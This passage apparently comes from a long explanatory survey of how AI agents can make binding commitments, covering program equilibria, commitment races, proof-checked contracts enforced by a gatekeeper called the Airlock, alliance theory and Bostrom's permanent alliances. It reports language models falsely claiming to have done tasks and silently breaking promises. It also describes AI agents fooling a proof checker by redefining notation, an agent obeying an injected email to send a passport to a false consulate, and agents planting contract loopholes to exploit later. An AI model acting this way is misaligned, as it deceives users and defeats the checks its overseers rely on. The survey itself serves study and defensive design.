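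The agents in these games had the same interests, so neither had a reason to disguise its code. The model had read the code beforehand, so the finished policies read nothing while they ran and would not have detected a partner that switched programs afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists such switching among the main difficulties for program equilibrium, along with code that nobody can fully inspect. Attestation could deal with the switching if the hardware were secure.

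### Why weights are harder to read

Lin and colleagues used written code because they see no workable way for one neural network to read another's weights. One obstacle is size, since a network may have millions or billions of weights. If two networks read each other, each would need to grow to take in the other, and its growth would then force the other to grow again.

The other obstacle is that very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. The order of units within a layer does not matter, so an engineer could rearrange a layer of 1,000 units in more than 10<sup>2,500</sup> ways without changing the network's answers. Two networks trained separately may also behave alike but have few weights in common. Source code can also vary without changing what the program does, as the extra spaces showed, but people and language models have learned to interpret its structure.

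Exact copies are easier to recognise. Two agents running the same published model can compare hashes of their weights, which will match without anyone having to agree on a text. Tennenholtz's design may therefore suit copies of an AI model better than it suits programs by independent authors, though the agents would also have to compare their instructions and memories.

Simulation would work on weights too, but it could take a lot of compute. With ε at 0.05, each decision would require about 19 extra runs of a large model on average. Each side would also need access to the other's weights, which developers guard closely, so the simulations would have to run on a protected machine.

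The agents can avoid most of this by leaving only the final decision to a short program. A large model could negotiate the terms in private and then submit 20 lines of code that both sides can read. Such a program is easy to check but may respond badly to events its author did not foresee. It also binds the agent only if the agent has no other way to act, which is one reason to use outside enforcement.

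### Bad bargains and credible threats

Readable programs make cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to harm them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1, the payoff from mutual defection, so two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

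Lopsided bargains can be stable too. Oesterheld described one to Filan in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first earns 1.8 on average and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program always defects if it finds any other arrangement. The second player could cooperate just over a third of the time, and the first would still earn slightly more than 1.

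So the players have to choose among equilibria, and their interests in that choice conflict. Proof and simulation don't settle the choice, since a designer could use either to support a lopsided bargain. There is also no obvious rule for responding to small departures from cooperation. If a partner cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, defecting against it every time would punish a minor fault severely, but ignoring the fault would encourage more.

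The same readability makes threats believable. Suppose two agents can share 10 units if their demands total no more than 10. Otherwise they fight, and each ends up with −5. An agent that merely says it will insist on 9 may be bluffing, because it would rather back down than fight. It can rule out a bluff by submitting a program that demands 9 and has no instruction for backing down. If the other agent reads the program before choosing, its best response is to accept 1.

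Here the victim would have been better off if it had been unable to read the program and the other side had known this. Being readable is also dangerous, because if an agent's code shows that it gives in to threats, others have a reason to threaten it.

### Racing to commit first

If the first agent to bind itself gets 9 of the 10 units, both will hurry to be first. In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a *commitment race* and warned that it could end in disaster. If both agents bind themselves to demanding 9 before learning what the other has done, they fight and each gets −5.

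In Kokotajlo's argument, thinking about the other side can be a disadvantage, in addition to the danger of haste, because an agent may conclude that its rival has already committed and that it must give in. It might have done better by committing before it considered the question. Agents that committed early for this reason would make their most important decisions when they knew least about the consequences. The race to commit could start before anyone published a program, if each side could predict what the other would do.

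If the players must submit their programs simultaneously, neither can get its program in first, which removes some of the pressure. Each can then submit a conditional program, which shares equally with any program that will do the same and refuses to accept less than half. Two agents with this policy would split the 10 units evenly. The policy fails if they disagree about what is fair, perhaps because one did more of the work and thinks it should get 6.

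Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the authors of the FairBot paper, has proposed a softer response. An agent should accept an unfair demand some of the time, but not often enough for the demand to pay. In this example, an agent that could have had 5 by sharing equally earns 9 if its demand succeeds and −5 if it fails. If *p* is the chance that the other accepts, the demand does not pay when

9*p* − 5(1 − *p*) < 5,

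which means that *p* must be below 5/7. The other agent would have to refuse at least 29% of the time. It could refuse a demand for 6 much less often, about 9% of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness would rarely lead to a fight. The agents would still fight occasionally, and the response deters only an agent that reads or predicts it before committing.

### Revealing secrets only to safe partners

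Some conflicts arise because each side has private information, one of Fearon's two explanations for war. Reading an agent's program may not reveal how strong the agent is or how much it values the prize. Job applicants with good test scores volunteer them, but a strong agent may withhold evidence of its strength because that evidence can also expose a weakness. For example, an army may be unable to prove how strong its defences are without revealing the gap in them.

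In 2023 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed programs that disclose information conditionally. The army's program would read the rival's program and release the plans only after checking that the rival's program will accept a settlement based on the evidence and will not attack the gap. As with programs that simulate each other, programs that each wait for the other to qualify could loop forever, and a small chance of going ahead without checking can end the loop.

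Sharing private information with a rival in return for a promise about its use works only if the rival can verify the information and the rival's program actually controls how the rival uses it. For example, if an army shares its plans and the rival's generals can also see them, a promise in the program's code will not protect the army. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that efficient settlements can be stable under suitable conditions, but the two sides still have to choose which settlement to aim for.

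Trusted hardware could help keep the information inside the program. Schlegel and Sun describe agents that inspect a secret on a protected machine, which deletes the secret if they do not reach a deal. A buyer could then evaluate an invention without being able to copy it. This depends on the machine having no leaks.

### Making failure less destructive

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study *safe Pareto improvements*, changes that leave no party worse off, whatever the outcome of the bargaining would have been. In their setup, two owners have each delegated a negotiation to a representative, such as an AI agent. Even if the owners have no idea who will win or how often the talks will fail, they can agree to change the representatives' instructions so that failure does less harm.

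In the example with 10 units, the owners could forbid fighting and let a deadlock leave both sides with nothing. They would also tell their representatives to treat this deadlock as if it were as bad as a fight, with a value of −5. The representatives then face what looks like the same game and should make the same demands. Suppose that 20% of negotiations would have ended in a fight, and that the others give each owner 5 on average. Each owner's expected payoff would rise from

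0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3

to 0.8 × 5 = 4. The improvement does not depend on knowing the 20%, since the owners gain from every fight they avoid and lose nothing otherwise.

The scheme works only if the representatives play the substitute game exactly as they would have played the original. If they realise that deadlock is harmless and make bolder demands, the guarantee no longer holds. In this example, both owners would be worse off if deadlocks rose above 40%. Each side must also be able to verify the other's instructions, or it might disarm while its rival keeps the option of fighting. Finally, the owners have to agree on the substitute, and they could disagree if one version favours one of them.

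Safe Pareto improvements would make a commitment race less dangerous without ending it. If both representatives committed to demanding 9, the owners would get 0 instead of −5. Conditional disclosure can prevent conflicts caused by private information but does little when two well-informed agents both want the larger share.

### The price of being readable

An honest player gives up the option to change its mind and shows the other side how it makes decisions, which may reveal its bargaining limits or trade secrets. Programs that match copies or search for proofs never leave the player with the payoff of 0. The simulating program carries a small risk of that payoff because it occasionally cooperates with a defector.

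In the mathematical model, a player that submits a defecting program gets no more than 1 against an exact-copy program or FairBot, and no more than 1 + 4ε against the simulating program, instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating. Outside the model, the player can try to write code that the reader analyzes incorrectly, or replace the program after the inspection. How hard this is depends on the reader's skill and the security of the hardware.

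Comparing two texts takes almost no computation. The simulating program has to run its opponent about 1/ε times, and a search for proofs can take far longer. None of these methods makes it possible to understand a large neural network well enough to predict it.

Each player reads the other's program for itself, so it has no reason to lie about the result, though it may make mistakes. It also has to trust whoever runs the programs, because the operator could show each player one program and run another unless the players can verify what the operator's machine is doing.

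## Contracts between AI agents

Agents that cannot read each other's code could agree on a contract and let an outside mechanism enforce it by controlling what each of them can do. Neither would then need to know what the other wants or how it makes decisions, much as people can sign contracts with strangers. The approach depends on how reliably a machine can enforce the agreement and how fully the parties can express what they want in terms a machine can apply.

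### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Without enforcement, an agent's promise may be worthless even if the agent does not intend to cheat. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow, and it agrees. If the chatbot runs only when the user writes to it, no reminder will come. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or set-up can carry out. The agent may promise an email but have no tool for sending one. It may not be running when the time comes. Or it may promise that somebody else will act ("A colleague will call you back") without being able to ask them. Anyone who knows the agent's set-up can spot an empty commitment immediately, whereas an ordinary broken promise is discovered only later.

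Tang and colleagues put 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar help to four small open models and to OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. They varied whether the agent had no tools, a scheduler, a long-term memory or a way to contact human staff, and whether the instructions explained what it could do after the conversation ended. A reply failed if the agent made an empty commitment, reported an action it had not taken, or promised something feasible without using the tool that would arrange it.

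| Model | No tools, limits not explained | No tools, limits explained | Scheduler, limits not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 21% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 30% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35% | 24% | 15% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 2% | 3% |

With no tools and no explanation, 46% of the small models' replies failed. Most of these were empty commitments, but in 9% of all replies the model claimed it had already done the task. Explaining the limits reduced the failure rate to 25%. The explanation made no difference when the models had a scheduler, and some still promised a reminder without setting one.

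The exact rates are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol helped grade the replies, including its own, and human annotators disagreed with some of the failures it found. Without those disputed failures, the failure rate for the small models would still be at least 31.5%. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests themselves, and the models did worse on those than on requests adapted from a collection of voice commands, where 26% of replies failed.

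Checking the replies with a program helped more than explaining the limits. When the program flagged failed replies and the model rewrote them, the failure rate without tools fell to about 3%, as measured by the same program.

An agent may also break a promise that it could easily keep. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models what they had publicly promised to do in a one-round game, then let them choose in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two options, they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking it. They mostly did not mention in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The researchers had assigned these promises, and a model might take its own more seriously. Some of the broken promises also did the other players no harm. Even so, a partner would be unwise to pay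 in advance because of such a promise.

### When one side has to pay first

Many useful deals require one side to act before the other. A customer may pay a builder long before the house is ready, and then has little power over the builder. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, turned this problem into a board game for AI agents. Two players cross a small grid of red and blue squares, and each step takes a chip of the matching colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing.

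With ordinary trading, the players swap chips immediately. In another version, they can only promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, and either may refuse when the move comes. Suppose that both squares next to the goal are blue and only one player has blue chips. Once that player has had help with its earlier moves, it can finish alone. It then gains 5 points by refusing to supply the chip the other player needs to enter one of those squares.

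Before the game starts, the players may also negotiate a contract. In a compiled contract, a separate judge model turns their agreement into a structured list of who pays for which square. Once both players approve the list, the game makes the payments automatically. In a natural-language contract, the judge model rereads the text of their negotiation before every move to decide whether the agreement applies. A third kind of contract divides up points at the end of the game instead of setting payments for squares.

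Two copies of the same model played each other on 80 boards. The table shows how often both reached the goal, and how many promises they broke when they had no contract:

| Model | Ordinary trading | Promises only | Promises and a compiled contract | Promises and a natural-language contract | Promises broken without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 43% | 76% | 55% | 23% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 82% | 86% | 65% | 1% |
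| Llama Maverick | 84% | 95% | 94% | 62% | 13% |
| Llama Scout | 78% | 71% | 69% | 65% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70% | 44% | 80% | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 51% | 26% | 68% | 29% | 94% |

On average, both players finished in 79% of games with a compiled contract, compared with 60% when they had only promises and 65% with ordinary trading. Almost all the improvement over promises came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, which had done badly without a contract. The Llama models gained nothing, even though Scout broke about half its promises. Sharing points helped very little, and both players finished in 62% of those games.

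Natural-language contracts, at 57%, did slightly worse than no contract. Only three of the 1,155 moves the judge approved fell outside the agreement, so its errors don't explain the result. The players seem to have relied too heavily on the contract. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to make further deals. They proposed half as many of these under a natural-language contract as under a compiled one. They cited the contract as a reason for 94% of their refusals.

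On boards where only one player needed help, a compiled contract raised that player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the score of the stronger player, who could manage alone. Both players scored more than they could have without dealing with each other in only 6% of these games. A more calculating agent in the stronger position might refuse to sign, or demand better terms. GPT-4.1 did bargain harder over points when the players could see each other's chips and position. The stronger player then gained a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden.

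These results come from models released in 2025, mostly with a single game per board. The game enforced compiled contracts perfectly and free of charge. Outside the game, something has to hold the money and make sure an agent does only what its contract allows.

### A gatekeeper that checks proofs

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a mechanism for this. They build on an idea of the computer scientist George Necula, who suggested in 1997 that a program from an untrusted source should come with a proof that it is safe to run. In the new design, every action an agent takes comes with a proof. The agent works inside the Airlock, a program that controls its access to the outside world:

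1. The parties write the contract in a formal language and sign it. The contract lists conditions that must always hold, a goal and usually a deadline.
2. Both sides use attestation to confirm that the machine is running the published version of the Airlock.
3. The Airlock takes charge of whatever is at stake, such as documents, passwords and money in *escrow*, which means that a neutral party holds it until the work is done.
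4. Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, for instance to make a payment, it submits the request together with a proof that the conditions will hold throughout.
5. The Airlock works out for itself which statement needs proving, and checks the proof. It carries out the request if the proof is valid, and otherwise returns an error message.
6. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the escrow without asking the client. If the deadline comes first, the client gets the money back.

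To state what the agent must prove, let *s* be a state, which is a record of everything the contract concerns, such as the money spent and the hotels booked. Let *C*(*s*) mean that the conditions hold in that state, and let *D*(*s*, *s*′) mean that the action could lead from *s* to *s*′ at some point while it is under way. The agent must prove that

*D*(*s*, *s*′) → *C*(*s*′)

for every possible *s*′ and for every state *s* that obeys the contract and fits what the agent can see. If a payment might trigger a fee, for example, the agent has to show that the budget would cover the fee as well. It also has to prove that *D* describes at least one outcome of the action. Otherwise an action that nobody had described would pass automatically.

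### A refused booking and an accepted one

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency, whose AI agent will arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros of the family's money, including fees. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the ratings come from a model and a prompt that both sides chose at signing. It may send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and 300 euros in escrow, and the agency will receive the money for completing the job.

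The agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a night there for 260 euros. The price is well within the budget, and the booking does not involve the passport. But the Belvedere has no rating, so the statement that its rating is at least 7 is false and has no valid proof, and the Airlock rejects the booking. The agent then asks for a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. If it asks again, it gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer.

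The agent next asks about the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and requests a night there for 900 euros. This time it can prove everything it needs to: the total spent would be 900 euros, within the 2,000 limit, the rating is at least 7, and the passport stays where it is. The Airlock books the room and records the 900 euros, which leaves 1,100 for the other two nights.

A fixed limit of 600 euros a night would also have protected the budget, but it would have ruled out the Aurora. With proofs, the agent can spend 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others, for a total of 1,900.

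The same check stops an outsider from misusing the agent. In the example, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a false visa office. The agent tries to obey but fails, because it cannot prove that the address belongs to the consulate. It also cannot collect the 300 euros while the visa is pending. Once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it can prove both, and the family cannot withhold the money. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

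### Why finding a proof is harder than checking it

This design leaves the difficult work to the agent, because a proof is usually much harder to find than to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take dozens of divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, a formal proof is a list of steps that each follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a small program can check them one at a time. Finding the proof means choosing among countless possible steps, most of which do not lead to a proof. No general method can settle every statement the formal language can express.

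The agent may use any method to search for a proof, or have another AI system do it. A faulty proof does no harm because the Airlock rejects it.

Booking a hotel takes only simple arithmetic, but proofs become harder when circumstances change while the agent is preparing them. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs jobs on rented computers. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the most that the jobs can cost per minute, *h* the number of minutes needed to shut them down, and *B* the budget. The contract has to keep enough money in reserve for the shutdown:

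*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the bill is 900, the jobs cost 20 euros a minute and a shutdown takes 3 minutes. The left side comes to 960, so the condition holds. New jobs that raised the rate to 40 euros a minute would bring it to 1,020. The Airlock would block them, even though the agent has spent only 900 euros. The agent must also allow for how much the bill will grow between reading it and starting the new jobs.

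An agent that cannot find a proof in time has to abandon even a harmless action. The family's money would then be safe, but the family might not get its trip. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs they need, or how many resources the search uses.

### What "cannot break" depends on

Ciliberto and colleagues describe these contracts as commitments that AI agents "cannot break". They prove that the conditions hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The result makes no assumptions about the agent's motives, but it makes several about everything around the agent. The parties have to trust:

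- The proof checker, which must accept only valid proofs of the right statement. AI agents have already fooled one such system by redefining its notation, so that a trivial proof seemed to establish something more. This is why the Airlock writes out the statement itself. It can also run several checkers and require them all to agree.
- The isolation of the agent, which must have no other way to spend the money, send the documents or alter the records. An agent that knew the family's card number could ignore the budget. Isolation also depends on the attested hardware, which a determined owner may be able to defeat.
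- The descriptions of the tools, which must cover everything that could happen when the agent uses them.
- The wording of the contract, which must express what the parties actually want.

The tool descriptions are difficult to get right because the Airlock can check only its own records. Suppose it counted money as spent only when a bill arrived. The agent could make bookings worth 1,900 euros and then, before any hotel had charged the card, make as many again. The Airlock therefore records a limit for each payment before it sends the instruction. If every charge stays within its limit, then

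total charged ≤ total of the limits ≤ 2,000 euros.

The payment company controls whether charges stay within their limits. If it lets a hotel add 50 euros to an approved charge, the family may go over budget while the records show no breach. A hotel may also confirm a room and then give it to someone else. A digital signature proves that the confirmation came from the hotel, but not that the hotel will honour it.

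Even if every tool works as described, an agent can keep to the contract and still let the family down. The formal version of the travel contract defines each booking only by a hotel, a night and an amount, so the hotels do not have to be in the same city. The agent could book rooms in three different countries, obtain the visa and collect the 300 euros. It could also favour hotels that pay the agency a commission, as long as they have a rating of 7 and fit the budget. The refund covers only the escrow, so the family could lose up to 2,000 euros if the consulate refused the visa after the agent had made non-refundable bookings.

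Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that the contract allows but nobody wants. The parties could also reuse contracts that others have already tested. But an agent that is better than its partner at finding loopholes could propose a clause that contains one, keep quiet about it during the negotiation and exploit it later without breaking the contract.

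The claim that an agent "cannot break" a contract is therefore accurate in a narrow sense. An agent inside a sound Airlock cannot take an action that violates the written conditions, but it can comply in bad faith or do nothing until the deadline.

The proof also covers only one agent under one contract. The travel agency may have other agents that never enter an Airlock. If the agency runs its agent's model on its own servers, it can see whatever the agent sees, which is one reason to hide the passport's contents from the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracts and resource sharing between agents to a later paper. *Lean-Verified Handshake* describes a related checker for several agents that cannot inspect one another. In its model, cooperation is the only stable outcome in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. This result assumes a source that always reports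 the facts truthfully, which the agents would still have to find.

### Courts and reputations

Legal contracts work differently, by making a breach expensive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3. Suppose both players first sign a contract that requires anyone who does this to pay the other 3. Defecting against a cooperator now brings only 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 has this effect.

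The payment has to be larger if cheats are less likely to have to pay it, as with fines for job applicants who fail an audit. If only one victim in four obtains compensation, the payment must be more than 8. Few people would go to court over 300 euros, and the other side may be hard to find or have no money. An AI agent is not generally a legal person, so victims have to claim against the people or companies behind it. Compensation also cannot undo some harms, such as the leak of a passport. Escrow makes payment more certain by collecting the money in advance, and the Airlock can block an irreversible action before it happens.

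Courts cope much better with poor wording. A judge can ask what the parties meant, and would probably not let the agency keep its fee for rooms in three different countries. The parties also need the law when something fails outside the Airlock, for instance if a payment company exceeds its limits. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend recording in advance who will be responsible for each assumption. This becomes harder when agents deal with strangers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that open networks have no central authority, and that no single organisation can implement many of the necessary controls alone.

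Reputation can deter cheating without a court, but only if future partners will know what an agent has done. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. In single games without safeguards, the models always defected. *CoopEval* then tested repeated games with the same partner, records of each player's past behaviour, contracts for payments between players, and mediators to whom players could hand over their decisions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when the partners varied. An agent that can change its name has even less reason to protect its record.

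The safeguards did not depend on the models' goodwill. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for their choices. Cooperation increased when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common.

### The cost of binding an agent

An honest agent has to find a proof for every action, and sometimes has to give up a safe action because it cannot find one. Its client has to leave money in escrow but, as with a deposit, loses only the interest. In the travel contract, that is about 1.20 euros at 5% a year. Writing the contract takes more effort, but the parties can save some by reusing an existing one.

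An agent trying to cheat inside a sound Airlock cannot get a forbidden action through, however much effort it makes, because no valid proof exists for that action. To cheat, it would have to defeat the hardware, corrupt the records, find a bug in the checker or get a loophole into the contract before signing. Getting a loophole in may take very little effort, especially if the other side is a less skilful negotiator.

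The Airlock can check a proof with little computation. The checks that take more work come before signing, when somebody has to establish that the tool descriptions are accurate and that the formal conditions match what the parties want. Many users can share one inspection of a payment tool, but somebody has to read each new set of conditions carefully.

The Airlock's code is open, so both sides can inspect it and do not have to trust the machine's owner to run it faithfully. The owner could still switch the machine off, and the parties would then need another way to recover the escrow. The suppliers of the payment and booking tools have a more ordinary conflict of interest. A payment company that wants more customers may understate how far a charge can exceed its limit, so somebody independent should test its description.

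## Alliances that their members cannot leave

The travel agency's contract runs for 30 days at most, but an *alliance* may have to last far longer. An alliance is a group of agents that agree to act together, against or apart from others, and to share what they gain. Its members cannot list in advance everything they will need from one another, and any of them may get a better offer from somebody else. Bostrom suggested that advanced agents might be able to give up the freedom to accept such offers, permanently and in a way that others could verify.

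### Two against one

Suppose that three equally strong parties have to divide 100 units, and that any two of them can impose a division on the third. A and B agree to take 50 each. C, who would get nothing, offers A 60 to change sides. B is now left out and makes C a better offer, and so on:

| Agreement | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share equally | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C offers A 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
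| B offers C 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A offers B 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C offers A 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Each new agreement makes both of its parties better off than they were a moment before, so the bidding never has to stop. A division would be safe from further offers only if every pair already had the 100 units that it could take for itself:

*x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 100, *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>C</sub> ≥ 100, *x*<sub>B</sub> + *x*<sub>C</sub> ≥ 100.

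Suppose three parties are dividing 100 units, and any two of them can join to take the whole amount. A division is stable only if every pair receives at least 100 between them. Adding the totals for the three pairs counts each share twice, so the three shares would have to total at least 150, which is more than the amount available. Even an equal split fails, because any two parties with about 33 each could take 50 each instead.

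Italy received bids like these in the First World War. It had been an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed neutral in 1914. Austria-Hungary offered it some border territory to remain neutral, while Britain, France and Russia offered it more territory to join them. In May 1915 Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary.

A penalty for leaving can hold an alliance together, but it has to be large. If A and B split 100 units equally, C can offer either of them almost all 100 to leave. That member would gain nearly 50, so the penalty must be at least 50 to prevent this. If A and B split the units 60 to 40, C can offer the member with 40 a gain of nearly 60, so the penalty must be at least 60.

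### The danger after victory

Allies may also turn on each other once they have won. In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro went to war together and drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of its remaining European territory. The next year they disagreed over how to divide the land, and Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece.

In 2008, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of alliances whose members cannot make binding promises. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else. The survivors share everything in proportion to their power, but they can then repeat the process among themselves. A weak party that foresees this may refuse to join the group.

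In one example, A has a power of 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Any two could eliminate the third. But if A and B eliminated C, B would hold more than half of the remaining power and could eliminate A. The weaker member of every pair faces this danger and refuses to take part, so all three survive.

Adding D, with a power of 10, brings the total to 22, so D cannot win alone. It also cannot find partners for a smaller group, because it would hold more than half the power in any group of two or three and cannot bind itself not to eliminate the other members. A, B and C have 12 between them, so they eliminate D, the strongest party, and are then as safe from one another as before.

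By the same rules, D could save itself by becoming weaker. If it reduced its power to 3.5, A and B would prefer D to C as their third partner, because each of them would get a larger share in a group with less total power. The three would eliminate C, and D would end up with a third of everything. For this to work, D would have to convince A and B that it had really given up the other 6.5 units.

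Fearon's second explanation for war rests on a similar problem. A state that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may attack while it still has the advantage. An alliance can make its members stronger overnight. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, Benson and Smith (2021) ask why new alliances nevertheless rarely provoke preventive war. They argue that the prospective allies can compensate their common enemy with concessions, but only if there are limits on how powerful the alliance becomes or how quickly it takes effect.

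Suppose two rivals have to divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would settle both divisions and give the stronger state a 60% chance of winning everything, but each side would lose 10 units by fighting. The stronger state can therefore expect 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 units from fighting now. If its rival finds an ally and the stronger state's chance of winning falls to 10% next year, it can expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from a war then, and the rival will have no reason to give it anything. The stronger state would want 110 units this year to make up for that, but there are only 100 to give. If a weaker ally left it a 40% chance, it could count on 30 units next year, so 80 this year would be enough.

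Permanent alliances between software agents might form within minutes and change the balance of power completely. An outsider that expected this would have a strong reason to strike first.

### How often states keep their alliances

Governments cannot bind themselves permanently, and researchers disagree widely about how often governments help their allies in war. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, traces the estimates. Two studies from the 1980s found that states had honoured 27% and 23% of their alliances when war came. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) put the figure at 74.5% for the period up to 1944. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of 50%. The most recent estimate, from *What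 Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is about two-thirds over two hundred years.

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted as a promise. The early researchers asked only whether a state had joined its ally's war, while Leeds and colleagues first checked whether the treaty applied. When India and Pakistan fought in 1971, for instance, the United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. The American promise covered only communist aggression, so failing to fight for Pakistan did not break that treaty, although the United States had a separate agreement with Pakistan that did apply.

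Promises also differ in how hard they are to keep. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's 50% figure includes promises to stay neutral or not to attack. For promises to defend an ally, the figure is 41%.

Reliability depends even more on the period. The percentages that Storm quotes for defence alliances imply that states honoured 36 of 59 commitments before 1945 and only 6 of 43 afterwards. Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, particularly in alliances with many members, but they attribute this to a small number of closely related cases.

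Some of these apparent failures depend on a narrow definition of help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted a state as taking part in a war only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. On this definition, the United States honoured none of its alliances between 1945 and 2003. The 1958 crisis, in which China shelled islands held by Taiwan, was counted as a failure. The American navy escorted Taiwan's supply ships, and the treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Another was the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend.

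The most serious problem is that enemies choose which alliances to test. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm and would hold 95% of the time if attacked, while the other 20 are shaky and would hold 30% of the time. If enemies attack four of the firm alliances and ten of the shaky ones, on average 6.8 of those 14 will hold. That is 49%, although 82% of all 100 would have held if attacked. War actually tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003.

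In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states were more likely to break their promises if their power or political system had changed since they signed, which hints at why alliances fail. Agents that can copy and redesign themselves would change far more than states do. Still, the record of alliances does not show that they are worthless, and it does not support a single figure for how far to trust one.

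### Bostrom's permanent alliances

Bostrom discusses permanent alliances when he asks whether agents that still enjoy art, games and friendship could survive a war for resources against agents that only work. In nature, when two species compete for the same resources, the less efficient one usually dies out. But Bostrom points out that agents can form alliances, and he expects each alliance to include both kinds of agent.

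Human allies can change sides, but more advanced agents might be able to prove that they never will, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and by using technology to control their own motivation. When war broke out, the growing coalitions would bid for agents that had not yet committed themselves. Some of the fun-loving agents might get good terms from the coalition that eventually won. No member could change its allegiance after the victory, so these agents would be safe for ever.

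A weak agent can be very valuable in this bidding. If one coalition has 49% of all power and another has 48%, an uncommitted agent with the remaining 3% decides which wins. It could demand a large share of the spoils and a guarantee of its way of life. But its position would be much worse if there were many other uncommitted agents, or if a coalition could copy its existing members instead of recruiting new ones. Agents that joined the losing side would have no protection. Bostrom also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that kills everyone, which he admits is a significant assumption.

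Loyalty alone would not keep the fun-loving members safe either. Suppose two allies start equally rich, but one's wealth grows by 10% a year while the other, which spends more on enjoyment, sees its wealth grow by 5%. After a century the second has less than 1% of their combined wealth, even if both have kept their promises.

Bostrom therefore thinks the winning alliance would also have to control its own internal development. It might tax agents that only work, subsidise those that also do other things, and ban the most dangerous kinds. An alliance with no outside rivals and no possibility of internal revolt would be a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine or an agreement among leading powers. Even a moral code might be enough if everyone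 followed it and it provided for its own enforcement.

A smaller power could not do the same, because rivals that devoted no resources to enjoyment would outgrow it. Bostrom concludes that fighting a war first would be a "costly and risky detour", and that creating a singleton directly would be better.

### What binding does to the three parties

Permanent commitment would end the bidding over the 100 units. If A and B bind themselves to an alliance that gives each of them 50 units, A cannot accept a better offer from C, even one of 99 units.

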